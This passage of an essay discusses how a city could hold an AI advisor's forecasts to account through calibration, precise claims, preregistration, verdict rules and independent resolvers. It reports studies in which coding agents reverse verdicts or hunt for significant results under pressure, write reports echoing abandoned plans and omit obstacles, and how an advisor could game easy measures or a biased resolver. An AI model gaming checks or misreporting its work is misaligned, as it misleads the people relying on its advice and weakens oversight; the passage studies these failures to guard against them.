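| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, settling conjectures it chose | 62% | 10% |

Not all models are overconfident. Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence in the authorship task, and in the question-answering study Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. Scores also varied widely in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Each score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence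 each time would average 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, but five models did worse than guessing this way would.

Of these tasks, the conjectures are the most like the work of an advisor that picks its own questions. After the researchers removed 13 unsuitable problems, the model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine. Letting the model pick the problems probably widened this gap, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will keep many that it has overrated.

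The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking problems. It solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Someone who had seen that record could discount the model's next "80%" and still use it to decide what to try first. The main advantage of a number over a word is that a principal can compare it with results and correct for the error.

These tests all concern a model's confidence in its own answers or abilities, but forecasts of events are closer to what a city wants from an advisor. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had several models forecast 1,499 events in late 2025. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Much of an advisor's work is predicting that something will happen if the city acts, so a similar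 bias would make its recommendations look better than they are.

### Splitting a recommendation into claims

"Re-time the signals" is neither true nor false, so the city can't check it directly. But it can ask the advisor which claims the recommendation depends on.

The advisor should start with a forecast of what will happen if the city follows the advice. In the bus case, that is an 80% chance that the average delay in June will be 5.0 minutes or less. The city also needs to know the chance of the same result if it leaves the signals alone. If the advisor puts that chance at 25%, it is claiming that the new timings make a large difference. If it says 78%, the advice is hardly worth the engineers' time, even though the first forecast is the same. Once the city acts, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the city has to use the similar junctions it leaves alone as a comparison.

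The parties should next list the advisor's assumptions. The advisor might assume that the engineers finish all 40 junctions by 15 May and that the roadworks nearby last through June. For each assumption, the parties should write down who will check it and what follows if it fails. Missing the 15 May date could cancel the forecast, because the city would not have followed the advice. If the roadworks end early, the forecast might stand, but the comparison with other junctions would become more important. Anything not on the list, such as rain, counts as a risk that the 80% already includes, because otherwise the advisor could blame every failure on a broken assumption.

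Finally, the advisor should name an observation that would show the recommendation was wrong. A delay of 5.3 minutes would not show this, because a prediction made with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a journalist who declared a forecast wrong after a court upheld a law, although the forecast had given the law a 25% chance of surviving.

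The city can get around this by looking for a result that would be rare if the advice was good and common if it was useless. Suppose delay at the 40 junctions falls no further than at the comparison junctions. The advisor might put the chance of this at 10% if the new timings work and 90% if they do nothing. If the city was 75% sure that the timings work, this result should lower its confidence to 25%, because (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25. The result would give the city good reason to reconsider the advice, as the advisor agreed beforehand, though it wouldn't prove the advice wrong.

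### The clarity test

Decision analysts use the clarity test to find out whether a claim is definite enough. A claim passes if someone who knew every fact about the past and the future, but refused to make any judgement calls, could say whether it came true. Here is the test applied to "this will improve traffic flow".

| Wording | What someone with all the facts would still have to ask |
| --- | --- |
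| This will improve traffic flow | The flow of what? |
| Buses will run less late | Which buses, and at which stops? |
| Buses through the 40 junctions will run less late, averaged over all stops | How much less, and when? |
| They will average 5.0 minutes late or less in June | Late by which timetable? How late is a cancelled bus? Does the week of the street festival count? Does 5.04 count as 5.0? |
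| The same, with a rule for each of those | Nothing |

The finished claim is longer than the original, but most of it is easy to write. It reads, "If the city re-times all 40 junctions by 15 May, there is an 80% chance that buses through them will average no more than 5.0 minutes late in June, rounded to one decimal place. If the city leaves the signals alone, the chance is 25%. The average covers every stop and every day of the month, measures lateness against the timetable in force on 1 May, and counts a cancelled bus as late until the next one arrives. The traffic office will calculate it from the operator's location records as they stand on 10 July."

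A number can make a claim look clearer than it is. Anthropic advises developers to replace vague criteria for their AI applications with measurable ones, and one of its good examples requires that 90% of errors cause "inconvenience, not egregious error". Anthropic acknowledges in a note beneath the example that a real criterion would have to define both terms. One way to find such gaps is to invent awkward results, such as an average of 5.04 or a diverted bus, and ask two people to decide separately whether the claim came true in each case. If they disagree, the claim needs another rule.

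Advice can pass a test without achieving the goal if the test's wording no longer matches that goal. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model answered two problems correctly only because the wording on the list lacked a condition. In one of them, setting a quantity to zero made an equation trivial. The researchers excluded both answers because they did not solve the problems that mathematicians had meant to pose. The city should therefore test the final wording as it tested each measure, by looking for ways to meet it without helping passengers.

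The imaginary judge also has all the facts, which no real judge does. The parties therefore need to name a source, make sure it publishes the figure they need, and say what happens if it stops.

### Claims written by language models

Writing all of this for every piece of advice is tedious, but language models can now do much of it. Bosse and colleagues built a system that starts from a news article or a company report. One agent searches the web and proposes rough questions about the future. Another adds precise rules for resolving each question, and others check that it is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

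Most of the surviving questions were good, but expert forecasters who rated 149 of them found 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% trivial or uninteresting. When an expert carefully resolved 100 questions by hand, three had no valid answer, two because the source named in the question did not publish the required data and one because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. With only three cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 8%, so the system has probably matched Metaculus but hasn't clearly beaten it. When models resolved the same 100 questions, they made four errors.

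A city could use a system like this to turn an advisor's recommendation into draft claims, but it would still have to watch for claims that are too easy to predict. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months. An advisor could fill its record with safe forecasts that such plans would miss that deadline.

The form of the question also matters. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs a model to avoid yes-or-no questions and ask for a specific short answer, such as a name or a date. For the buses, a city could ask for the chances that delay will be below 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5 minutes. The advisor would then have less to gain from proposing an easy target.

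### Precision and importance

The demand for checkable claims has a drawback, since the easiest things to specify are often minor. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of questions that a model had written from news reports. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimated, subjectively by their own account, that more than 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

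A checkable requirement can also miss part of a serious goal. Anthropic's guidance replaces "safe outputs" with a requirement that a content filter flag fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic. Anyone can check that, but an application could meet it and still give dangerous medical advice in polite language. Kent's poets were also right that some important judgements are hard to word exactly. A city that accepted only precise claims might get plenty of claims about June delays but no judgement on whether its transport plan makes sense.

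It is better to link several precise claims to the large question than to go back to vague advice. Suppose the city wants to know whether buses will carry 30% of trips into the centre by 2031, and the advisor gives that an even chance. The advisor can then list earlier indicators and estimate how likely each one is if the city will reach 30% and if it won't. The last column is calculated the same way as before.

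| Indicator | Chance if the city will reach the goal | Chance if it will not | Chance of reaching the goal after a yes or a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers finish all 40 junctions by 15 May | 98% | 98% | 50% or 50% |
| Average bus delay in June is 5.0 minutes or less | 85% | 75% | 53% or 38% |
| Bus trips rise by at least 5% within a year | 60% | 20% | 75% or 33% |
| Car trips into the centre fall by at least 2% within a year | 40% | 10% | 80% or 40% |

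The city can use the table to recognise a trivial indicator. It can check whether the junctions are finished, but that is equally likely either way, so it is no evidence about the goal. The June delay is weak evidence. Bus and car trips are much stronger evidence, but the city can't treat them as independent because people who switch to the bus affect both.

Some evidence suggests that answering smaller questions helps with larger ones. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had a model research and forecast three to five subquestions for each. With this material, the average squared error of the main forecasts fell from 0.141 to 0.132, and the improvement held in 94% of random resamplings of the data. Some of the gain may have come from doing more research, and doing it two days later. The experiment did not test whether indicators can track a goal over several years.

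An advisor could also overstate how informative its indicators are. So the city should ask the bus operator or a rival advisor to fill in the two columns of probabilities independently and to add some indicators, as with the candidate measures. The city should also keep the 2031 claim on the list, with its own probability and date, because that claim is about the result the city cares about.

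## Fixing the standard before the result is known

Even when a claim is precise, people can disagree about whether the advice succeeded once they know the result. Suppose average delay at the 40 re-timed junctions falls from 6.0 minutes to 5.3 in June, while pedestrians there wait 5 seconds longer than before. At the comparison junctions, which the city left alone, average delay falls by only 0.1 minutes. The advisor and a sceptical official may agree on all these figures, yet the advisor can truthfully call the result a success because delay fell seven times as far as it did at the comparison junctions, while the official can truthfully call it a failure because the advisor gave an 80% chance of 5.0 minutes or less.

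The figures are estimates calculated from the data. "The advice worked" is a verdict on what those estimates show, and reaching it requires a rule. If nobody has written that rule by July, whoever writes the report will choose it after seeing the estimates.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two can differ. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. Coding agents are language models that can open files and write and run programs. In each run the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and wrote a conclusion. Each agent did 20 runs with an ordinary prompt and another 20 with a prompt that told it to explore defensible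 approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis".

An estimate is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero, conventionally less than 5% of the time.

| | Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | Codex, ordinary prompt | Codex, told to favour the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
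| Significant estimates in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded in favour | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates hardly moved, and chance could explain the small rise, but its verdicts reversed. Codex changed little on either count.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Such a rule might allow a favourable verdict only if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code concluded in favour in 2 of the 9 runs without a rule under the ordinary prompt, and in at least 10 of 12 under the other prompt. But the other prompt led to 16 more favourable verdicts and only three more plans without a rule, so those three plans cannot explain the increase. At least six of the eight runs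 with a rule under that prompt must also have ended in favour, compared with none of the 11 under the ordinary prompt.

The written conclusions differ more sharply. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of the 20 quoted the rule from the plan, but only 2 did under the other prompt. In one run, the agent introduced a new way of counting after it had the results. In another, the main test in the agent's own plan was not significant, and the agent relied on a looser count instead. Writing a rule in advance gave little protection when the same agent could decide whether to apply it.

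This evidence comes from one dataset, and only one of the two agents gave in to an instruction that openly asked for favourable results. A milder prompt, which told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, had much less effect. Favourable verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. People's verdicts are also only loosely tied to their test results. Among the 73 human teams, the share of tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

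The wording of a request can change a model's verdict even when the model does no calculation. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions. When the summary showed a genuine effect, the model described it correctly in all 30 runs with a neutral request. When told to be as "brutally critical as possible", it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. When the study was too small to settle the question, a request to look hard for positive signs produced a wrong conclusion in all 30 runs, compared with one in 30 for the neutral request. The model usually erred by declaring too confidently that there was no effect, so the error did not favour the user. A second language model graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

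The principal can therefore distort a verdict as easily as the advisor can. An official who never liked the signal project could ask an AI system in July for a harsh review of the June figures and get one. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to reach the right conclusion from whether that conclusion stays the same under irrelevant cues. A more capable advisor might reach the right conclusion more often and still be just as easily swayed by such cues. If the city wants a model's help with the July report, it should write the prompt in April.

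### Agents that search for a result

The figures in these experiments stayed fixed or nearly so, but agents may also search for better figures, depending on how someone phrases the request. Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed four published political-science datasets that showed little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one analysis after another. The results were most inflated where the research design left the most choices open.

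An open question can lead an agent to search for a significant result without any such trick. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test chosen before seeing the data would come out significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. Agents also tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. A city makes much the same request if it asks in July, "What did the new timings improve?"

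### Reports that drift towards the plan

An advisor can also misdescribe how it produced its figures. For example, it might plan to calculate delay from every bus's location records, find a third of the records missing, and fill the gaps from the timetable. If its report then describes only the original plan, the city will trust a figure that is partly guesswork.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for this pattern in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the agent's stated plan, the automatic log of its actions, and its final report. They sorted the steps in all three into six types, such as reading, writing and running programs. Then they calculated what share of the report's steps appeared in the same order in the plan, and what share did in the log. For example, an agent might plan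 to read a file, change it and run a test, but instead read it, change it twice and never run the test. If its report describes reading, changing and testing, all three steps match the plan but only two match the log.

Overall, the reports resembled the plans no more than they resembled the logs. But the further the agents had departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled those plans. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, which may be reasonable for a summary, but a reader cannot reconstruct the work from them.

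Because there are only six types of step, a report can resemble the plan without containing anything false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check individual statements against the log, but it agreed with a human coder on only 55 of 99, so they drew no conclusion about how many were untrue. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

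Preregistration mainly produces a detailed plan, and the more detailed the plan is, the more of it a report can repeat even if the advisor didn't follow it. Anyone who wants to check whether the advisor did should therefore look at the log and the code.

### How to preregister the bus forecast

The finished claim about the buses already covers much of what the city has to preregister, but the record needs several more entries.

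| Entry | What the city records |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | An 80% chance of 5.0 minutes or less with the new timings, and 25% without them |
| Calculation | The program that turns the operator's location records into an average |
| Comparison | The list of junctions that the city will leave alone |
| Exclusions | Trips with no location signal for more than half the route, and nothing else |
| Verdict rule | What the city will conclude from each possible combination of results |
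| Source of the advice | The model's exact version, the full prompt, and every earlier attempt |
| Help with the report | The prompt for any model that will help to interpret the June figures |

The city should try the whole calculation on last June's records before it commits. A trial run might show that some buses report two positions at once, or that nobody knows which timetable applied on a public holiday. These questions are easy to settle while no one gains from the answer. The city could also give the same records to several AI agents, ask each for the average delay, and write a rule for every choice on which they differ. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents capture much of the variation in how human researchers analyse the same data, and make their analytical choices explicit.

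Most records of this kind leave out the rule for reaching a verdict from the figures, although it takes only a few lines to write.

| June results | Verdict on the recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Records are missing for more than 10% of trips | No verdict; measure again in September |
| Delay falls by at least 0.5 minutes more than at the comparison junctions, and pedestrians wait at most 7 seconds longer | It worked; keep the timings |
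| Delay falls by that much, but pedestrians wait more than 7 seconds longer | It helped buses at too high a price; revise the timings |
| Delay falls by less than that | It did not work; restore the old timings |

The city reads the rows from the top and stops at the first one that applies. The limit is 7 seconds because an extra 7.5 seconds for every pedestrian would cancel a gain of half a minute for every passenger. To choose the half-minute threshold, the city can check how often the gap between the two groups of junctions changed by that much in past months, when nobody had adjusted the signals. If it often did, the threshold is too low.

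This rule settles the July argument, in which the official and the advisor were each right about a different claim. Delay fell by 0.6 minutes more than at the comparison junctions and pedestrians waited only 5 seconds longer, so the recommendation worked. The forecast of 5.0 minutes or less was wrong and goes on the advisor's record as such.

The city should finish the record before the engineers change the first signal. By 29 June most of the month's delays are already in the operator's files, so a forecast made then deserves little credit. The city should store the record where neither it nor the advisor can edit it, such as a public registry that displays the upload date. If the text is confidential, the city can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even a comma changes the code, so when the city releases the document in July, anyone can check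 that it is the one from April.

A date on a document does not prove that the advisor filed no others. An advisor could register ten forecasts, ranging from 4.5 to 6.0 minutes, and later show the city only the one that came true. To prevent this, the registry has to list everything the advisor has filed, or the city has to accept only one entry per question.

Some amendments are unavoidable. For example, if the bus operator replaces its location system in May, the old program may no longer run. The city can amend the record as long as nobody involved has seen any June figures. Each amendment needs a date and a reason, and the earlier version should stay visible. It is better to handle foreseeable problems with a rule written at the start, such as which backup source to use if the location records fail.

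**Departures.** Any change made after the June figures start to arrive counts as a departure from the record, not an amendment. In July the traffic office first runs the calculation exactly as registered and publishes the answer, even if something looks wrong. Then it lists every departure, who asked for it, whether that person had seen the figures, and what the verdict would be without it.

Suppose the advisor points out that a street festival closed four junctions for a week, and that the average without that week would be 4.9 minutes instead of 5.3. The city can publish both numbers, and 4.9 may be the better guide to an ordinary month. The forecast still fails, because the registered claim covered every day of June.

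The traffic office also has to report every registered claim, including those that no longer interest anyone. It may look for surprises in the data, but it can't count them as successes. If night buses unexpectedly run two minutes less late, the city can register a claim that they will do the same in September, then check whether it holds.

### What happened when human researchers had to register

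Medicine has the longest experience with this procedure. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Researchers had registered the main outcomes of the 25 later trials in a public database beforehand, and only two of those trials (8%) showed a benefit.

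Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over those decades. For example, ordinary care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. Without a registered main outcome, researchers could have presented some of these benefits as the one they had been looking for.

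Registration does much less if nobody compares it with the final report. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a letter of correction. The average trial correctly reported 76% of its registered main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The registrations were already public, so any editor or reviewer could have made the same comparison before publication.

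Some psychology journals now offer registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before the researchers collect any data, so an exciting result no longer helps them get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of topic, because 41 of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. Among the other 30, the figure was still only 50%.

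How much the researchers write down also matters. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Brodeur, Cook and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking. This is the practice of trying different analyses until one is significant, and it leaves too many results just past the threshold for significance. Registered trials showed no meaningful difference from unregistered ones, but trials that had also filed a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Researchers who write a full plan may be more careful in other ways, so the plan may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a registry entry with only a title, a date and an outcome seems to do little, because researchers can still choose the analysis later.

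The studies by Goldacre and Brodeur are the most useful of the four for the city. They suggest that setting the standard early achieves little unless the city also writes down the calculation and the rule for reaching a verdict, and has someone check the July report against both line by line.

### When another attempt costs almost nothing

A heart trial takes years, so no researcher can run it 15 times and publish the best result. Testing a language model by asking it questions takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that because such experiments are cheap and involve many defensible choices, they are unusually easy to bias and hard for a reader to check.

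Vaccaro demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro tested for anchoring in language models in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the prompt, the question, the distance of the first number and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the combination, the results showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring. A researcher could even pick three different models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

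Repeated attempts make a lucky success more likely, and so does choosing among several measures. If a worthless prompt has a 5% chance of giving an impressive result, 15 independent attempts have a 54% chance of producing at least one. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many came before it.

Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration template with entries that a study of people would not need:

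- the exact version of the model and its settings, including limits on length, time and retries
- every prompt word for word, since small changes in wording can change the answers
- the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- a rule for refusals and malformed answers, which a researcher could otherwise drop or retry selectively
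- the version and prompt of any model that grades the answers

Before the result is known, the researcher declares the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, and which analyses will test a hypothesis and which will only explore the data.

The pilot history is the most important addition for a city that takes advice from an AI system. An official who wants the signal project to go ahead could ask for a forecast in 15 ways and register only the most encouraging answer, say 80%. The advisor would have done nothing wrong, but the registered forecast would be the highest of 15. The city can prevent this by fixing the prompt first, asking five times and registering the median. It should take the history from the system's logs, because people forget unsuccessful attempts.

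### When the data already exist

Preregistration normally works because nobody can look up the answer. In April, the June delays haven't happened yet. But a city may also want to judge a re-timing that it carried out last year in another district, and those bus records are already on a server. An agent with access to them could calculate the result in a minute, then write a plan and a "forecast" that appear to predate its seeing the data. The city can keep the records from the agent until the plan is registered, and log who opens them. Even then, the model may have read about the result in training.

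*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a related problem. Researchers increasingly use language models to measure things, for example by sorting thousands of complaints by topic, and they can adjust the prompt until the model gives the counts they want. Registering the prompt doesn't rule this out, because the documents and the model already exist and the researchers could have tried other prompts first. The paper proposes that researchers settle the method on current models, register it together with a rule about which future models qualify, and then run it once on the first qualifying model that a company releases. They can't tune the prompt to that model before registering it, because the model does not exist yet.

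They tested this with two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first, models had to identify which of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Presumably none were, since the reviews predate public language models. In the second, models saw 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to say on which day the person ate fewer calories. In the full set of diaries, it was the second day half of the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt, settings and format) on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it pushed the result at least three percentage points above the true value, then checked whether it also worked on the next model.

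| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both tasks, on the first model released after registration | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row comes from the researchers' own use of the method. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Someone who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited two weeks on average for the next model. The hacks also failed at least 60% of the time when the researchers imitated a cheat who registers whichever configuration has worked best so far. With models from only one company, the figure was at least 50%, though from small samples. The method did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect.

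Most of the food-diary hacks were probably luck, which makes them easy to defeat. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration in that task, 24% crossed the three-point threshold. Configurations that crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so past success predicted almost nothing. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the level at which the result would count as significant. In the peer-review task, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model, which suggests that some configurations had a lasting effect. A new model therefore protects well against a prompt found by trial and error, but less well against one that biases most models in the same direction.

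A city that wanted a model to sort passengers' complaints before and after the re-timing could use this method. The rule about future models has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the families of models that qualify, setting limits on price and minimum quality, and stating when to discard a model that gives too many unusable answers. If the city could reject the next model for unstated reasons, it could keep rejecting models until one gave the answer the city wanted.

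Gunsilius and colleagues instead let the agent look at the data and correct for this afterwards. Unlike a human researcher, who can't forget a result, an agent can be reset and run again. They rerun it many times on random parts of the data and measure how often it chooses the same analysis as before. They then measure how often it does so among the parts where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally. The second rate divided by the first is the selection multiplier, λ.

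The correction applies to the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Bayes' rule gives the chance of such a result among the occasions when the agent chooses that analysis:

P(result this strong | chosen) = P(chosen | result this strong) × P(result this strong) / P(chosen) = λ × p

If an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 but is twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looks good, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought high rates of false findings down to near 5%.

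One advantage of the method is that it does not depend on the agent's own account of its behaviour. When GPT-6 Luna analysed data on immigration and support for welfare, it explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The correction requires that the agent's way of choosing is stable, that the prompt does not depend on the data, and that nobody steers the agent halfway through. It also takes many runs. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that specifying everything in advance would avoid the problem, but they argue that it would give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The city loses little by giving up that flexibility in a forecast about June, but rerunning the agent may be the better choice for a study of ten years of old bus records, where nobody yet knows what to look for.

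### Registering an easy or irrelevant measure

A city can follow the whole procedure and still learn nothing about the quality of the advice it receives. For example, the advisor can register the easy forecast that lateness at the last stop will fall in June, after the university term ends. The forecast is precisely worded and registered early, nobody departs from the plan, and the forecast comes true.

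The city can check this with old data by applying the registered claim to each of the past five years, when nobody re-timed the signals. If lateness at the last stop fell in all five Junes, another fall this year is almost no evidence that the new timings work. The registered chance of success without the change should show this too, but an advisor with an easy measure has a reason to set that chance too low. The city should run the check itself or ask someone other than the advisor for the figure.

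An irrelevant measure can pass this check. Suppose the signals' clocks have drifted apart by several seconds every year, and the advisor forecasts that they will stay within one second of each other this June. That would be new and hard to achieve, but it might not save passengers any time. No one can tell this from past data, so someone has to compare the measure with the goal the city wrote down at the start. An auditor who only compared the July report with the registration would find nothing wrong with either forecast.

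## Having someone else set the standard and decide the result

An outsider can do three jobs for the city: choose the measure, collect the data and decide whether the claim was correct. Doing one of them well does not make up for a conflict of interest in another. If a neutral board chooses a good measure but the advisor supplies the data, the advisor still has much control over the result.

| Job | Who might do it in the bus case | What can go wrong if the advisor does it |
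| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the measure | The city's transport board, with suggestions from the bus operator | It picks lateness at the last stop, which falls every June anyway |
| Collect the data | A firm that puts its own location devices on a sample of buses | It loses the records of some trips, and most of those trips were late |
| Resolve the claim | An auditor who runs the registered program | It decides that the week of the street festival does not count |

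An outsider here means someone with no stake in the result, which may rule out people who seem independent. The bus operator does not sell advice, for example, but if the city pays it a bonus for punctuality, it has a reason to report short delays.

### Keeping advice out of its own score

Della Penna designed settlement factorization to let advice influence the decision but not the result the city uses to score that advice.

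1. The city turns each advisor's report into an official record of its claims, probabilities, assumptions and sources. People can still read the persuasive parts of the report, but those parts don't count as evidence.
2. The city makes its decision, using all the advice it likes, and records it.
3. For each advisor, a resolver produces a label, which is the result that goes into the scoring formula. In the bus case, the label is whether the average delay in June was 5.0 minutes or less. The resolver may use the decision, the bus records and other advisors' reports, but not the report of the advisor whose score depends on the label.
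4. The city writes its public explanation from the recorded decision and evidence, so that the explanation doesn't become a second, different verdict.

The city is scoring the advisor's forecast, so the forecast still goes into the formula, but it isn't used to determine what happened.

In practice the advisor usually still has some influence on the result. The resolver may have read the advisor's report in the news, or may be a language model whose developer trained it on the advisor's earlier answers. Della Penna measures this influence by comparing the actual resolver with a reference process, which follows rules fixed in advance and takes no input from the advisor's report. The leakage, ε, is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any result, across all the reports the advisor could make. If the reference process would find success 50% of the time in a doubtful case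 and the actual resolver would find it 54% of the time, the leakage is at least 0.04. The leakage includes any fixed bias in the resolver as well as the effect of the report.

The damage from leakage also depends on the label sensitivity, L, an upper bound on how much the advisor's score can change when the label changes. If scores run from 0 to 1, L is at most 1.

Suppose that under the reference process, the expected score for honest advice exceeds that for any dishonest alternative by at least a certain advantage. Della Penna proves that this advantage shrinks by at most 2Lε with the actual resolver, because leakage can lower the score for honest advice by up to Lε and raise the score for dishonest advice by the same amount. With L = 1 and an advantage of 0.10, the results are as follows.

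| Leakage | Largest possible loss | Advantage that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 2 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.08 | At least 0.02, so honesty still pays |
| 0.06 | 2 × 1 × 0.06 = 0.12 | Possibly −0.02, so dishonesty may pay |

The guarantee runs out at a leakage of 0.05.

A simple case shows that the loss can be this large. Suppose a claim has an even chance of coming true, and the advisor earns a point if its prediction matches the resolver's decision. With a fair resolver, predicting "success" or "failure" earns half a point on average. If the resolver is biased and finds success 56% of the time, "success" earns 0.56 and "failure" earns 0.44. The difference is 0.12, twice the leakage of 0.06. The advisor can benefit from this bias without contacting the resolver, as long as it learns which way the resolver leans.

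### Why higher stakes do not cure a captured resolver

When an advisor has an outside interest in the decision, a city can make honesty more attractive by paying more for good scores. Suppose the advisor's developer earns a fee for re-timing the signals, worth 0.10 on the same scale as the score. With a leakage of 0.04, honest advice has a guaranteed advantage of only 0.02, so the fee may outweigh it. If the city multiplies its payments by more than five, the guaranteed advantage exceeds 0.10 and outweighs the fee, as long as the fee doesn't grow too.

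With a leakage of 0.06, no multiplier gives the city that assurance, because larger payments increase the rewards for telling the truth and for pleasing the resolver in the same proportion. Multiplying the payments by five, for example, raises the possible gain from dishonesty from 0.02 to 0.10.

Random audits are a better use of the money. If the reference process is too expensive to use on every claim, the city can use it on a randomly chosen share p, which reduces the leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε. If the leakage starts at 0.06, auditing more than one claim in six brings it below 0.05. The advisor must be unable to predict or influence which claims the city will audit, or it can be dishonest only about the claims that won't be audited.

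The city can get a rough idea of the leakage by giving the resolver the same set of awkward cases twice, with and without the advisor's report. Suppose the resolver finds success in 60% of cases with the report and 54% without it. The reference process would give the same answer both times, so the resolver must differ from it by at least three points in one of the two runs, which means the leakage is at least 0.03, apart from sampling error. The test gives only a lower limit, because a different report might have had more effect, and the test would miss any bias the resolver has both with and without the report. To be sure that leakage is low, the city has to make it impossible for the report to reach the resolver. That is easy for the June average, which a program can calculate from location records.

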